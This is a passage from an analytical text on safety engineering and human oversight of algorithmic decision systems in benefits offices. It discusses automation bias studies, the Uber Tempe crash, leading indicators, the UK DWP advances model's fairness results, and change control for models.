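People are bad at watching a machine that is usually right. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes the irony that organisations install automation because it does a job better than people, then ask people to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Keeping staff only as a backup works no better, because their skills fade without practice. Leveson wants people to keep an active part in the work, though she concedes that nobody has worked out how to divide it between people and machines.

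### What a caseworker needs in order to disagree

Suppose the software in the hypothetical benefits office recommends stopping a payment, and a caseworker has to accept or reject the recommendation. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports long interviews with 13 human resources and banking professionals after an experiment. These professionals put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A caseworker will probably do the same, so the office has to set the goal of avoiding wrongful stops.

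A person who reviews the system's recommendations needs the authority to reject one without asking permission, and enough time to work out whether she should. If a proper check takes 25 minutes, she can do about 17 in a seven-hour day. An office that sets a target of 40 leaves her ten and a half minutes per file, and has in effect decided that most checks will be incomplete.

Her information has to be independent of the model. If her screen shows only the register entry that raised the flag, she has nothing to check it against, so she also needs the payslip or a phone call to the household. The order in which she sees the information may matter too, because she is as prone to confirmation bias as the writers of a safety case. The office could have her read the payslip and note a provisional view before the recommendation appears. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for decisions that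 cut off money.

If she is told that the tax register runs a month late for people with irregular shifts, she knows what to check. A general warning that the model makes mistakes will not help her much. She also has to know what the software's labels mean. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials misread a fraud marker.

The professionals in the experiment complained that they could not judge the final decisions without feedback, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. Appeals provide some feedback, but only about contested decisions to stop payments. Nobody appeals when a payment wrongly continues. The office would therefore have to re-examine a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations and give each caseworker the results for her own files.

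### How people respond to software's advice

The caseworker in the Avola scenario showed automation bias when she trusted wrong advice. People show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, when they discount good advice, often after seeing the software make a mistake. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, concludes from earlier research that how experts respond depends heavily on the setting.

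Gaudeul and colleagues ran their experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from a model that used gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "fair" model that left both out. The researchers told the second group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

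Most participants would have earned more by always following their model, whether it was the fair or the discriminatory one. But even when the model rated one applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Yet even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. The discriminatory model also put Italian applicants at a disadvantage, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. A reviewer can therefore reject much of a model's advice and still make decisions that reflect its bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the study for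 the European Commission, warns that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

People may also follow advice selectively, when it suits what they already think. Gaudeul and colleagues describe such a pattern in their conclusion, but their analysis gives it only limited support. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with a model as without one.

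*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, but the cadets were not noticeably more likely to accept correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

Rejecting good advice can hurt claimants too. Nava PBC, which developed a chatbot that explains benefit rules to caseworkers, describes a randomised trial with 125 of them. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 40 per cent, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. In practice, however, caseworkers tended to use it less over time. A caseworker who stops consulting a good tool may go back to turning away people who qualify.

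These results give an office no reason to assume that its staff will approve everything or that they will catch the errors. The professionals in Italy and Germany earned about five euros each for choosing among strangers, and they had no backlog or team leader. In a benefits office with a target of 40 files a day, accepting the recommendation may be the only way to finish on time.

### Why staff depart from the procedure

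The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that overdosed several patients, is an example of how design can produce operator error. Operators originally entered the treatment settings twice, once beside the patient and once at the console. After they complained, the manufacturer changed the console to display the first entry and let them confirm it with the return key. Operators soon learned to press the key the required number of times without reading the settings. An operator who did this had failed to check, but a replacement would have picked up the same habit. In an AI system, a button marked "I have reviewed this recommendation" also encourages people to confirm without reading.

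Designers and users also have different mental models of a system. A designer's model covers typical cases, such as a claimant with one employer and a monthly payslip. A caseworker learns that model in training, then revises it when she meets agency workers with three employers. Her revised model may be more accurate than the manual, but it may also be wrong, for example if a long run of correct flags has convinced her that a flag means fraud. Dobbe adds that the people affected also form models. A claimant who believes that a computer makes the decision may see no point in phoning.

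Because the manual lags behind the work, staff seldom follow it exactly. Leveson cites studies in which even nuclear plant operators modified their instructions, usually for reasons that made sense given their workload. So investigators can nearly always find a broken rule after an accident, which helps explain why they attribute so many accidents to operators.

Suppose the benefits office's rule is to stop a payment if the household has not replied within ten working days. One caseworker waits longer because the family is in a shelter where post arrives late. Another stops payments on the eighth day to meet her monthly target. Both have broken the rule, and if the office punishes every breach, the first caseworker will stop protecting the family and the second will learn to hide what she does.

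Leveson advises monitoring departures to find out why they happen, then redesigning the work. The office could let caseworkers record a departure and its reason in one line, and could review the entries every month. It might then add an exception for shelters and drop the monthly target.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the operator and the company did.

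The operator streamed a video on her phone for the whole trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down towards the phone. The vehicle's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. If she had been watching the road, she would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

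Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking by one second, partly so that the operator could take control. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Five months earlier, it had removed the second operator from its test vehicles and given the remaining one both jobs, watching the road and making notes on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The division had no corporate safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

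The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also faulted Arizona's oversight of testing, and the pedestrian for crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The investigators noted that people are worse at detecting failures when automation seldom fails, so a more reliable system can make its operator less attentive.

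Leveson criticises the official report on a 1995 airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, for a similar division between causes and contributing factors. It listed the pilots' errors as causes and the confusing navigation software only as a contributing factor. In Tempe, Uber could not have made its testing safe just by replacing the operator, even though she broke a company rule against using phones and NTSB had good grounds to say that her attention would have changed the outcome. Before Uber resumed testing, it brought back the second operator, turned the car's emergency braking back on and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

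### Three design principles in a benefits office

The fourth of Dobbe's lessons draws on three of Leveson's design principles: redundant paths, incremental control and error tolerance.

Redundant paths give people more than one way to reach a safe state, so a single error cannot block them. In the benefits office, the caseworker, the appeals desk and a duty manager could each restore a payment, using a shared list that records who has acted. Stopping a payment should be harder, and might require a verified document and a colleague's agreement. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, because sending the plane round again is almost always safe there, but at a busy city airport the same manoeuvre has brought planes too close to others taking off. Restoring a payment can also create a hazard if the office later demands the money back from a family that has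 spent it, so the office would need a rule on who bears that cost.

Incremental control means acting in small steps, with time and feedback between them. The caseworker could first phone the household, then ask for a document, then withhold only the disputed part of the payment, and stop the whole payment only if the evidence supports it. An instruction should also expire when circumstances change. During a test of a B-1A bomber, an engineer ordered the weapons bay door to close while a mechanic's safety device was blocking it. The order stayed active for several hours, and when the mechanic removed the device, the door closed and killed him. In the benefits office, a pending instruction to stop a payment should expire as soon as new proof arrives.

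An error-tolerant system lets people see a mistake and reverse it before it does unacceptable harm. The office could delay each payment stop by five working days, show the caseworker any reply that arrives in that time, and give her a button to cancel the stop. A daily list of the payments she has stopped would help her find errors that got past the delay, and the office could correct them with a same-day emergency payment. Some people will receive money they are not entitled to for another week because of the delay. Whoever approves the system should accept that cost openly, or managers may shorten the delay when budgets tighten.

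### Testing whether oversight is real

An office can start with the overturn rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject. The model in the earlier example flagged 180 faulty claims and 196 sound ones. If every flag comes with a recommendation to stop the payment, a perfect reviewer would reject 196 of the 376 recommendations, or 52 per cent.

| How staff review the 376 recommendations | Rejected | Sound claims stopped | Faulty claims missed |
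|---|---|---|---|
| They check every file correctly | 196 (52%) | 0 | 0 |
| They reject 196 at random | 196 (52%) | about 94 | about 94 |
| They accept nearly everything | 19 (5%) | at least 177 | at most 19 |

If the rate is 5 per cent, the oversight is failing, because at least 177 entitled households lose their payments. A rate of 52 per cent is little evidence that the oversight works, since staff could reach it by tossing a coin.

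Time per case helps to show whether caseworkers are checking the evidence. If opening and reading a payslip takes at least three minutes, a caseworker who decides in 40 seconds has not checked it. The office should look at the share of decisions made in less than that minimum time, because an average can hide them. It should also record whether the caseworker opened the payslip, since a decision may take longer only because the software is slow.

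Seeded errors test how well staff check recommendations. The office adds fictitious files with wrong recommendations to the queue and counts how many the staff reject. It also needs fictitious files with correct recommendations, because rejecting good advice was the more common mistake in the West Point comparison. If staff catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the true detection rate probably lies between 67 and 89 per cent. That is precise enough to judge a team, but a handful of files per person would be too few to judge any one caseworker reliably.

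If errors are more frequent in the test than in real work, staff will probably look more alert than they are. Staff should know that the office runs such tests, and the payment system must block any fictitious case from reaching a real household. If many people miss the same error, the office should first look at what their screens showed.

The last check is how the office treats staff who reject the system's recommendations. Someone outside the team can compare the steps needed to accept and to reject a recommendation, find out whether time spent on rejections counts towards targets, and read the appraisals of the staff who reject most often. If accepting takes one click while rejecting takes a written justification and a team leader's signature, a low overturn rate may reflect the paperwork more than the quality of the model. The office could instead ask for a one-sentence reason for either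 decision, and have the team leader review a random sample of both.

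## Monitoring a system in use

Caseworkers may work quite differently after a year with a model than they did in their first month, without anyone deciding that they should. An office that tests them only in the first month would miss this change.

### How a safe system drifts

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied industrial accidents, explained in the 1990s why this happens. Managers look for cheaper ways to do the work, and staff look for easier ones. Overspending shows up in the accounts and overwork in sick leave, but often nothing warns anyone that the work has moved closer to an accident. The work therefore tends to keep moving closer to one, in small steps that each seem sensible.

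In the hypothetical benefits office, caseworkers at first phone every household before stopping a payment. When a colleague leaves, they phone only families with children. Nothing seems to go wrong, so this becomes normal practice. By autumn they send a letter instead, and new staff never learn that the safety analysis relied on the calls.

Kroll and colleagues connect this "drift towards failure" with risk estimates that assume the system will be maintained. Maintenance here includes continuing to follow procedures that seem unnecessary, as the phone calls did.

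Leveson thinks organisations can detect the drift because it isn't random. Pressure from cost and workload pushes in a known direction, so an analyst can predict which safeguards staff will drop first and monitor those.

### Turning assumptions into warning signals

A leading indicator is a measurement that shows risk is rising before a loss occurs. Safety specialists have mostly looked for indicators, such as a maintenance backlog, that would work across a whole industry. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, Leveson (2014) proposes deriving them from the assumptions behind one particular system's safety analysis. Each indicator should warn that an assumption is becoming less reliable. A Flight Safety Foundation (2018) presentation on this approach adds that an assumption may have been wrong from the start or become wrong over time.

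The benefits office can go through its hazard log and list what has to remain true for each control to work. For each assumption it then chooses a signal, sets a threshold and names the person who must act. The figures below are illustrative.

| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: the tax register is at most a month behind | Age of the register entry behind each flag | 5% of entries in a week are older than a month | The data manager tells caseworkers to get a payslip before using older entries |
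| Staff: caseworkers read the evidence | Share of decisions made in under three minutes | 10% in a month | The team leader re-examines those files and reviews the targets |
| Appeal: people know how to challenge a stopped payment | Monthly phone calls to 20 households whose payments stopped | Four or more don't know how | The head of appeals rewrites the letter and contacts everyone who received it |
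| Workload: each caseworker gets at most 17 flagged files a day | Files assigned per caseworker | More than 17 on three days in a month | The office manager holds back new flags while payments continue |
| Law: the model uses the legal definition of income | Bills and regulations that would change the definition | Any proposal | The legal officer orders an update and suspends the affected flags if it is late |
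| Supplier: the model changes only with the office's consent | Scores for 50 fixed test files, run every night | Any score changes | The contract manager suspends the flags until the supplier explains |

These signals give different amounts of warning. A bill may give the office months to prepare, but by the time it notices hurried decisions, someone may already have lost a payment. The office phones people about appeals because a low number of appeals could mean either that it makes few mistakes or that people can't find the form.

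The office should set thresholds before it sees the figures, or a manager with a bad result can decide that it is normal. When a complaint reveals an assumption that isn't on the list, the office should add it, since the method can't produce a signal for an unlisted assumption. Leveson argues only that her approach may succeed where general indicators have had limited success.

### Reading a falling overturn rate

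Suppose caseworkers correctly review all 376 flags from the earlier example in the first year, so the overturn rate is 52 per cent. If the rate falls to 30 per cent in the second year, the model may have improved, or the caseworkers may have become less careful.

| | Better model | Weaker review |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Sound claims flagged | 77 | 196 |
| Recommendations rejected, all correctly | 77 of 257 (30%) | 113 of 376 (30%) |
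| Entitled households that lose a payment | 0 | 83 |

The office can check whether review has weakened by having someone re-examine a few of the recommendations that caseworkers accepted. If it has, 83 of the 263 accepted recommendations are wrong, or about 32 per cent. A random sample of ten would then include at least one mistake about 98 per cent of the time.

The rate also varies by chance. With about 31 flags a month, it could differ from 52 per cent by up to 18 percentage points without any real change, so a monthly threshold would have to allow for that. A full year's figure is accurate to about five points, but by then many families may have lost money.

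### The model and the system around it

The model is usually the easiest part to monitor. Software can track its accuracy and compare how often it flags different groups. Software can also detect data drift, a growing difference between incoming data and the data the model learned from.

All of these measures can stay steady while the system becomes less safe. Suppose a new printing contractor sends the office's letters a week late. The model still flags the same households, but families have less time to reply and more of them lose their payments. The office would notice this in appeals, complaints and the time families wait for money. Staff workarounds can also reveal problems. If caseworkers keep a private spreadsheet of households that the case software loses track of, the software has a fault that its own reports don't show.

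An office that monitored only complaints would learn of some faults too late. If the tax authority starts sending monthly incomes where the model expects weekly ones, a data check can catch the change the same day, while the first complaint might take weeks to arrive. Both kinds of monitoring depend on someone keeping figures, which nobody did for Avola's errors.

### When a system marks its own work

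To measure accuracy, the office needs to know the right answer for each file, and it usually takes that answer from its own decisions. Those decisions can be wrong in two ways. Caseworkers investigate only flagged files, so a faulty claim that the model missed goes on record as sound. And if a caseworker wrongly stops a payment, the office records the model's flag as correct. Retraining on these records teaches the model to repeat both mistakes. Dobbe describes the same loop in predictive policing, where officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and developers can use the resulting data to retrain the model or test a new one.

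To check for faulty claims the model missed, the office picks some unflagged files at random and has caseworkers review them without knowing why they received them. In the earlier example, the model missed 20 faulty claims among 9,624 unflagged files, so a sample of 500 would contain about one. If the model deteriorated and missed 200, the sample would contain about ten. A sample of this size can therefore reveal a serious decline but not a slight one.

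To correct wrong decisions, the office needs a second reviewer who cannot see the first decision. Random selection doesn't correct them, because the same caseworkers decide the sampled cases.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance, which they repay later. After auditors reported around 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests for advances over 18 months, the Department for Work and Pensions introduced a machine learning model to help detect such requests. The department designed its own monitoring for the model and doesn't present it as an application of Leveson's method.

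The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk ones to an employee, who approves or declines the advance. The department's public record of the algorithm, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that the employee does not see the risk rating or know that the model made the referral. Previously, every claimant had to attend an appointment in person before receiving an advance. A model that refers only some requests can spare many honest people a delay, provided it doesn't concentrate the checks unfairly on a few groups.

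Outsiders spent years trying to find out whether it did. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that an early audit report found some evidence of bias towards older claimants and noted weekly fairness checks. MPs asked for the latest results, "in confidence if necessary", according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. The department's annual report mentioned a fairness analysis that raised no "immediate concerns", but Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* notes that the department had not published the results.

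Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained an 11-page internal analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had "not yet done enough" to understand the effects of machine learning. The department then promised to publish its analyses, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*.

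### The 2025 fairness assessment

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) gave the first detailed results, covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, the department calculated how likely the model was to refer a request, and how likely an employee was to decline the advance after a referral. It divided each figure by the same figure for a comparison group, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. It called a difference "notable" if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

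| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Advance declined after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

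The model was 49 times as likely to refer people aged 66 and over. The department advises caution about that figure, and this age group made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.

People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred, yet employees declined a smaller share of their requests. They were therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to go through a check that ended in approval. If employees declined 30 per cent of referrals in the comparison group, for example, they would be 3.3 times as likely. The department acknowledged that for some ages the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it and repeat the analysis, but kept it in use, citing minimal concerns of discrimination or unfair treatment.

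Referrals of UK and non-UK nationals were about equally likely to end in refusal. Someone who cares mainly about the accuracy of each referral could call that fair. But non-UK nationals were referred more often, and the share of them who went through a check and then got their advance was more than twice the share among UK nationals.

The department counts an outcome as "good" if both ratios move in the same direction, which is too lenient. Couples passed because both their ratios were below 1, but the model referred them almost as often as single people, and their referrals were only about a quarter as likely to end in refusal. A test that included the size of the second ratio would have flagged this result for investigation.

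Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the department could measure, because too few of the people the model rated high-risk had answered the department's optional equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

### What the department counts as correct

The assessment treats a referral as correct if an employee declined the advance. If an honest claimant can't find a document and the employee wrongly declines the request, that error improves the model's score. The department also trains the model on past outcomes of advance requests, so the error may influence later referrals. Hiding the model's rating from employees stops them from copying it, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

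The department does use a random control sample. It sends employees some requests that the model rated low-risk, mixed in equal proportions with high-risk ones. It reports that fraud was 2.9 times as common among the model's high-risk referrals as in the random sample. But if half the sample was high-risk, an unweighted comparison could not give more than 2, because the sample's fraud rate would be half the high-risk rate even if the low-risk half contained no fraud. The department must have weighted the sample, compared the referrals with only part of it, or meant something else by "equal proportions", but it doesn't explain which.

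The department also hasn't used the sample to publish an estimate of total fraud. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), Sir Peter Schofield told MPs that the department has no formal programme of random sampling to measure what share of advance requests is fraudulent. It infers the amount from wider statistics, which gave a range of £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. The department does use random sampling to measure fraud and error across whole benefits. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) states that this sampling covered 91 per cent of benefit spending in 2025–26. The estimates include £1.2 billion that public bodies underpaid by mistake, and a fraud model isn't designed to find such losses to claimants.

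The assessment also includes one measure of the wider system, the delay in payment. The median delay was one day for requests that the model referred and an employee approved, and zero for requests that no fraud control had flagged. This figure is useful, but it doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it leaves out people whom employees wrongly turned down. They can appeal in the usual way, but there is no separate process for decisions that began with the model. Unless staff link appeals to referrals, the department can't use appeal results to learn how often those refusals were wrong.

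### From the 2025 audit to the new trial

The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* noted that the model over-referred non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and over, who were more likely to have to find extra evidence. The report put estimated savings since May 2022 at £4.4 million. In December 2025, Schofield gave a similar figure of under £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 declined requests. He argued that the department's wider controls had prevented far more fraud.

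The number of people checked needlessly is harder to establish, because the department withholds how often it uses the model. If one referral in four led to a refusal, 7,000 refusals would mean 21,000 people referred and then approved. If one in ten did, the number would be 63,000.

Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported that the department had withheld 17 fields of the algorithm record and did not clarify whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. Caroline Selman of Public Law Project said the small savings raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. The department replied that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call". It says fraudsters could use the withheld details. That is a reason to keep the model's features secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold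 how many people in each group were referred and cleared.

Trendall expected an "effectiveness assessment" due in 2026 to include details of the retraining. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the letter on 3 September.

In August, the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it accepted the department's confidential evidence that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards work. But a model can refer one nationality more often without using nationality, if it uses features that are more common in that group. These assurances therefore don't explain the ratio of 2.27, although that figure covers all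 foreign nationals and may not apply to EU citizens.

In October, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the results were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister answered that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The minister gave no figures for the advances model, which refers requests for review before payment.

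The department is now testing AI on a much larger task, choosing which existing Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff had already reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and found a smaller share incorrect than the department expected, so it has good reason to want to select claims better. It could publish from the start how many people in each group it reviews and clears, which its 2025 assessment of advances did not include.

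## Maintaining, changing and retiring a system

The Department for Work and Pensions promised to retrain its advances model after finding that it referred older claimants too often. Retraining may fix that fault, but it also produces a new model, and the department's evidence about the old one may not apply to it. A safety analysis covers the system as it was at the time of the analysis, so anyone who changes the system, even to make it safer, has to check which of the analysis's conclusions still hold.

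Maintenance can also create hazards while it is under way. Suppose the hypothetical benefits office takes its website down for a three-day upgrade. Households can't upload payslips, but the case software keeps counting the ten working days they have to reply, and some miss the deadline.

### Changes that should reopen the analysis

An office can correct a spelling mistake in a letter without a hazard analysis. It should decide beforehand which larger changes require a review, because the person making a change often can't see what depends on it.

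| Change | What it could break | What to analyse again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on last year's decisions | The model may copy caseworkers' mistakes, or flag different households at the same overall accuracy | Who gets flagged, group by group |
| A new data source, such as energy use at each address | Caseworkers don't know its typical errors | Payment stops based on the new data, and how a household can correct it |
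| An amended law | The model, letters and manual may switch to the new rule on different dates | Decisions on files that cover both periods |
| Staff cuts | The remaining caseworkers can't check every flag | Every control in the hazard log that relies on a person |
| A new use, such as choosing whom to visit at home | A flag that used to prompt a phone call now sends an investigator to the door | The losses and hazards, from the first step of STPA |
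| A supplier's update to an underlying model | The tests behind the approval describe a model that nobody is using any more | Those tests, and the work of everyone who reads the output |

Staff cuts are the easiest of these changes to miss. Software teams usually have some procedure for releasing new code, but a finance director can abolish three posts without changing the software. The director should have to report the cuts in the same way as a data scientist who retrains the model.

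Updates to a supplier's tool can also go unnoticed. Suppose the tool drafts an office's letters with a language model that another company hosts. The host updates its model, the supplier changes nothing, and the letters begin to leave out the deadline for appeals. The office's contract should guarantee notice of such updates and time to test them. The contract may not be able to guarantee a return to the old version, because the host can withdraw that version, so staff should keep standard letters they can send without the tool.

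### One change, step by step

Suppose parliament decides that from 1 January the wages of children under 21 no longer count as household income. The benefits office could handle the change in seven steps.

1. Describe the change. The data manager writes down what will differ (the model, the letters and the caseworkers' manual), what will stay the same, and the date.
2. Find the assumptions and constraints it touches. She searches the hazard log for every entry that involves income.
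3. Repeat that part of the analysis. Analysts return to the action "stop a payment" and look for new contexts. In January, a family correctly leaves its daughter's wages off the form. The model compares the form with a December register entry that includes them, and flags the family for undeclared income.
4. Test. The team runs 50 files in which the new law changes the right answer and 50 in which it doesn't. Caseworkers then handle some of these files in the real case software.
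5. Approve. The executive who accepted the system's remaining risk makes the decision, not the developers.
6. Watch. For two months, a second caseworker checks every stopped payment in households with a working child. The office has already set the number of errors at which it will suspend the flags.
7. Keep a way back. Reinstalling the old model would bring back the old law. If the new version fails, the office will have to check these households' files by hand.

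In an emergency, such as when the model is causing wrongful stops, a duty manager should be able to suspend its flags at once and complete the other steps afterwards.

### How two banks managed their models

Many software teams automate part of this procedure. Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, is a set of practices for building, testing, releasing and monitoring models with as little manual work as possible. Dobbe and Wolters (2024) point out in *Toward Sociotechnical AI* that an automatic test checks the new model but not how people and other software will use its output. A new version can pass the test even if staff need to interpret its scores differently.

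The researchers studied two Dutch banks in late 2021 and early 2022. One bank used machine learning to sort alerts about possible money laundering, and the other used it to choose which customers to email about investing. The researchers interviewed 18 people, of whom 11 had some involvement with the models and seven came from regulators and civil society organisations. They grouped 24 vulnerabilities from earlier literature into eight dimensions and compared them with the interviewees' accounts.

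| Dimension | What can go wrong | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | Designers leave out part of the process | Data scientists described the model's features in terms that the bank's analysts couldn't understand |
| Bias and error | The model is wrong, or wrong more often for some groups | The marketing model relied too much on one feature, which its makers noticed only after launch |
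| Interpretation | People misread or over-trust the output | The employee checking the marketing list saw only customer numbers |
| Performative behaviour | People change what they do because of the model | Criminals who learn how detection works could avoid it |
| Adaptation | Users work differently from what designers expected | Staff hardly used some of the finished models |
| Dynamic change | The world, the law or the data shift | The fall in share prices in March 2020 made the marketing model's output unusable |
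| Downstream impact | Errors spread to other processes | A privacy officer found it hard to keep track of where the bank used its models' outputs |
| Accountability | Nobody clearly answers for the result | The marketing bank had not formally assigned responsibility for its model |

The most serious gap in change control was at the bank that used models to detect money laundering. A new version of a model had to pass several checks, including one by an independent validation team. But the IT department owned the models' input data and could change it without a comparable check, so the data scientists had to keep asking about planned changes. The bank had also tested one model outside the case software its analysts used, and when the first results appeared in that software, some alerts had no transactions attached. The bank that used a model for marketing relied on an outside firm to adjust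 it. That bank also overwrote the final list of selected customers every week, which made past selections hard to reconstruct.

Dobbe and Wolters propose ten guidelines. A team from several disciplines should set the system's boundary and write an initial specification of the whole process before anyone experiments with a model. The team should test that process before launch, monitor it afterwards, and give the different people involved a way to report problems. The other guidelines cover topics such as transparency, shared knowledge and a safe culture. The researchers did not test the guidelines in practice. Their evidence is narrow, since both banks relied on the same outside company for their MLOps and the researchers interviewed no customers. Wolters was also affiliated with a company, Deeploy.

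The gap over data probably matters even more to public bodies, which often depend on another organisation's registers. A benefits office can't require the tax authority to follow the office's change procedure, but it can agree on a notice period with the authority and test incoming data before the model uses them. Testing in the real case software is equally useful in any office.

The banks' priorities are a poor guide for public agencies, however. The bank looking for money laundering accepted more false alarms to miss fewer criminals, and a benefits office that did the same would investigate more households that are entitled to their benefits. Claimants also have no other office to go to, whereas an investor can unsubscribe from unwanted emails. A small municipality is also unlikely to have an independent validation team, so it may have to share one with its neighbours.

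### Approving changes in advance

While a regulator reviews each change separately, the old model keeps making the errors the change was meant to fix. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of AI medical devices get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan as part of its application to market the device, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new application for each one.

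The FDA first finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024, extending it from machine learning to AI-enabled software in general, according to Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. A plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact, according to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. Plans apply only to changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and any such change outside the plan still goes to the FDA for review. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the guidance also covers labelling and quality obligations and includes a flowchart for deciding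 when a change needs a new submission.

A benefits office could use the same idea when it retrains a system each quarter without changing the features or data sources, because it can write the tests before it knows the results. A new data source, a new use or a supplier's switch to a different underlying model should go through a separate review, because nobody can yet say what to test for.

The plan should compare each version with the one the executive originally approved. If it instead allowed each retraining to wrongly flag up to 2 per cent more households than the previous version did, wrongful flags could rise from 196 a year to about 249 after 12 quarterly retrainings (196 × 1.02¹²), even though every version had passed. The plan should also expire on a set date, or earlier if staffing falls below the level that the safety analysis assumed. A public body can meet this staffing condition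 because it controls both the model's use and the staff around it, whereas a maker of medical devices can't promise how many nurses a hospital will employ.

The choice of tests matters most, because advance approval lets a harmful change through faster if the tests measure the wrong thing. In Amsterdam, a corrected model passed the city's chosen fairness test but then showed different biases in use.

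### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a task caseworkers did by hand. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city followed guidelines for responsible AI. Calling the pilot an example of change control is an outsider's interpretation.

The city took many precautions. The model used 15 features and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how it reaches a score. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide.

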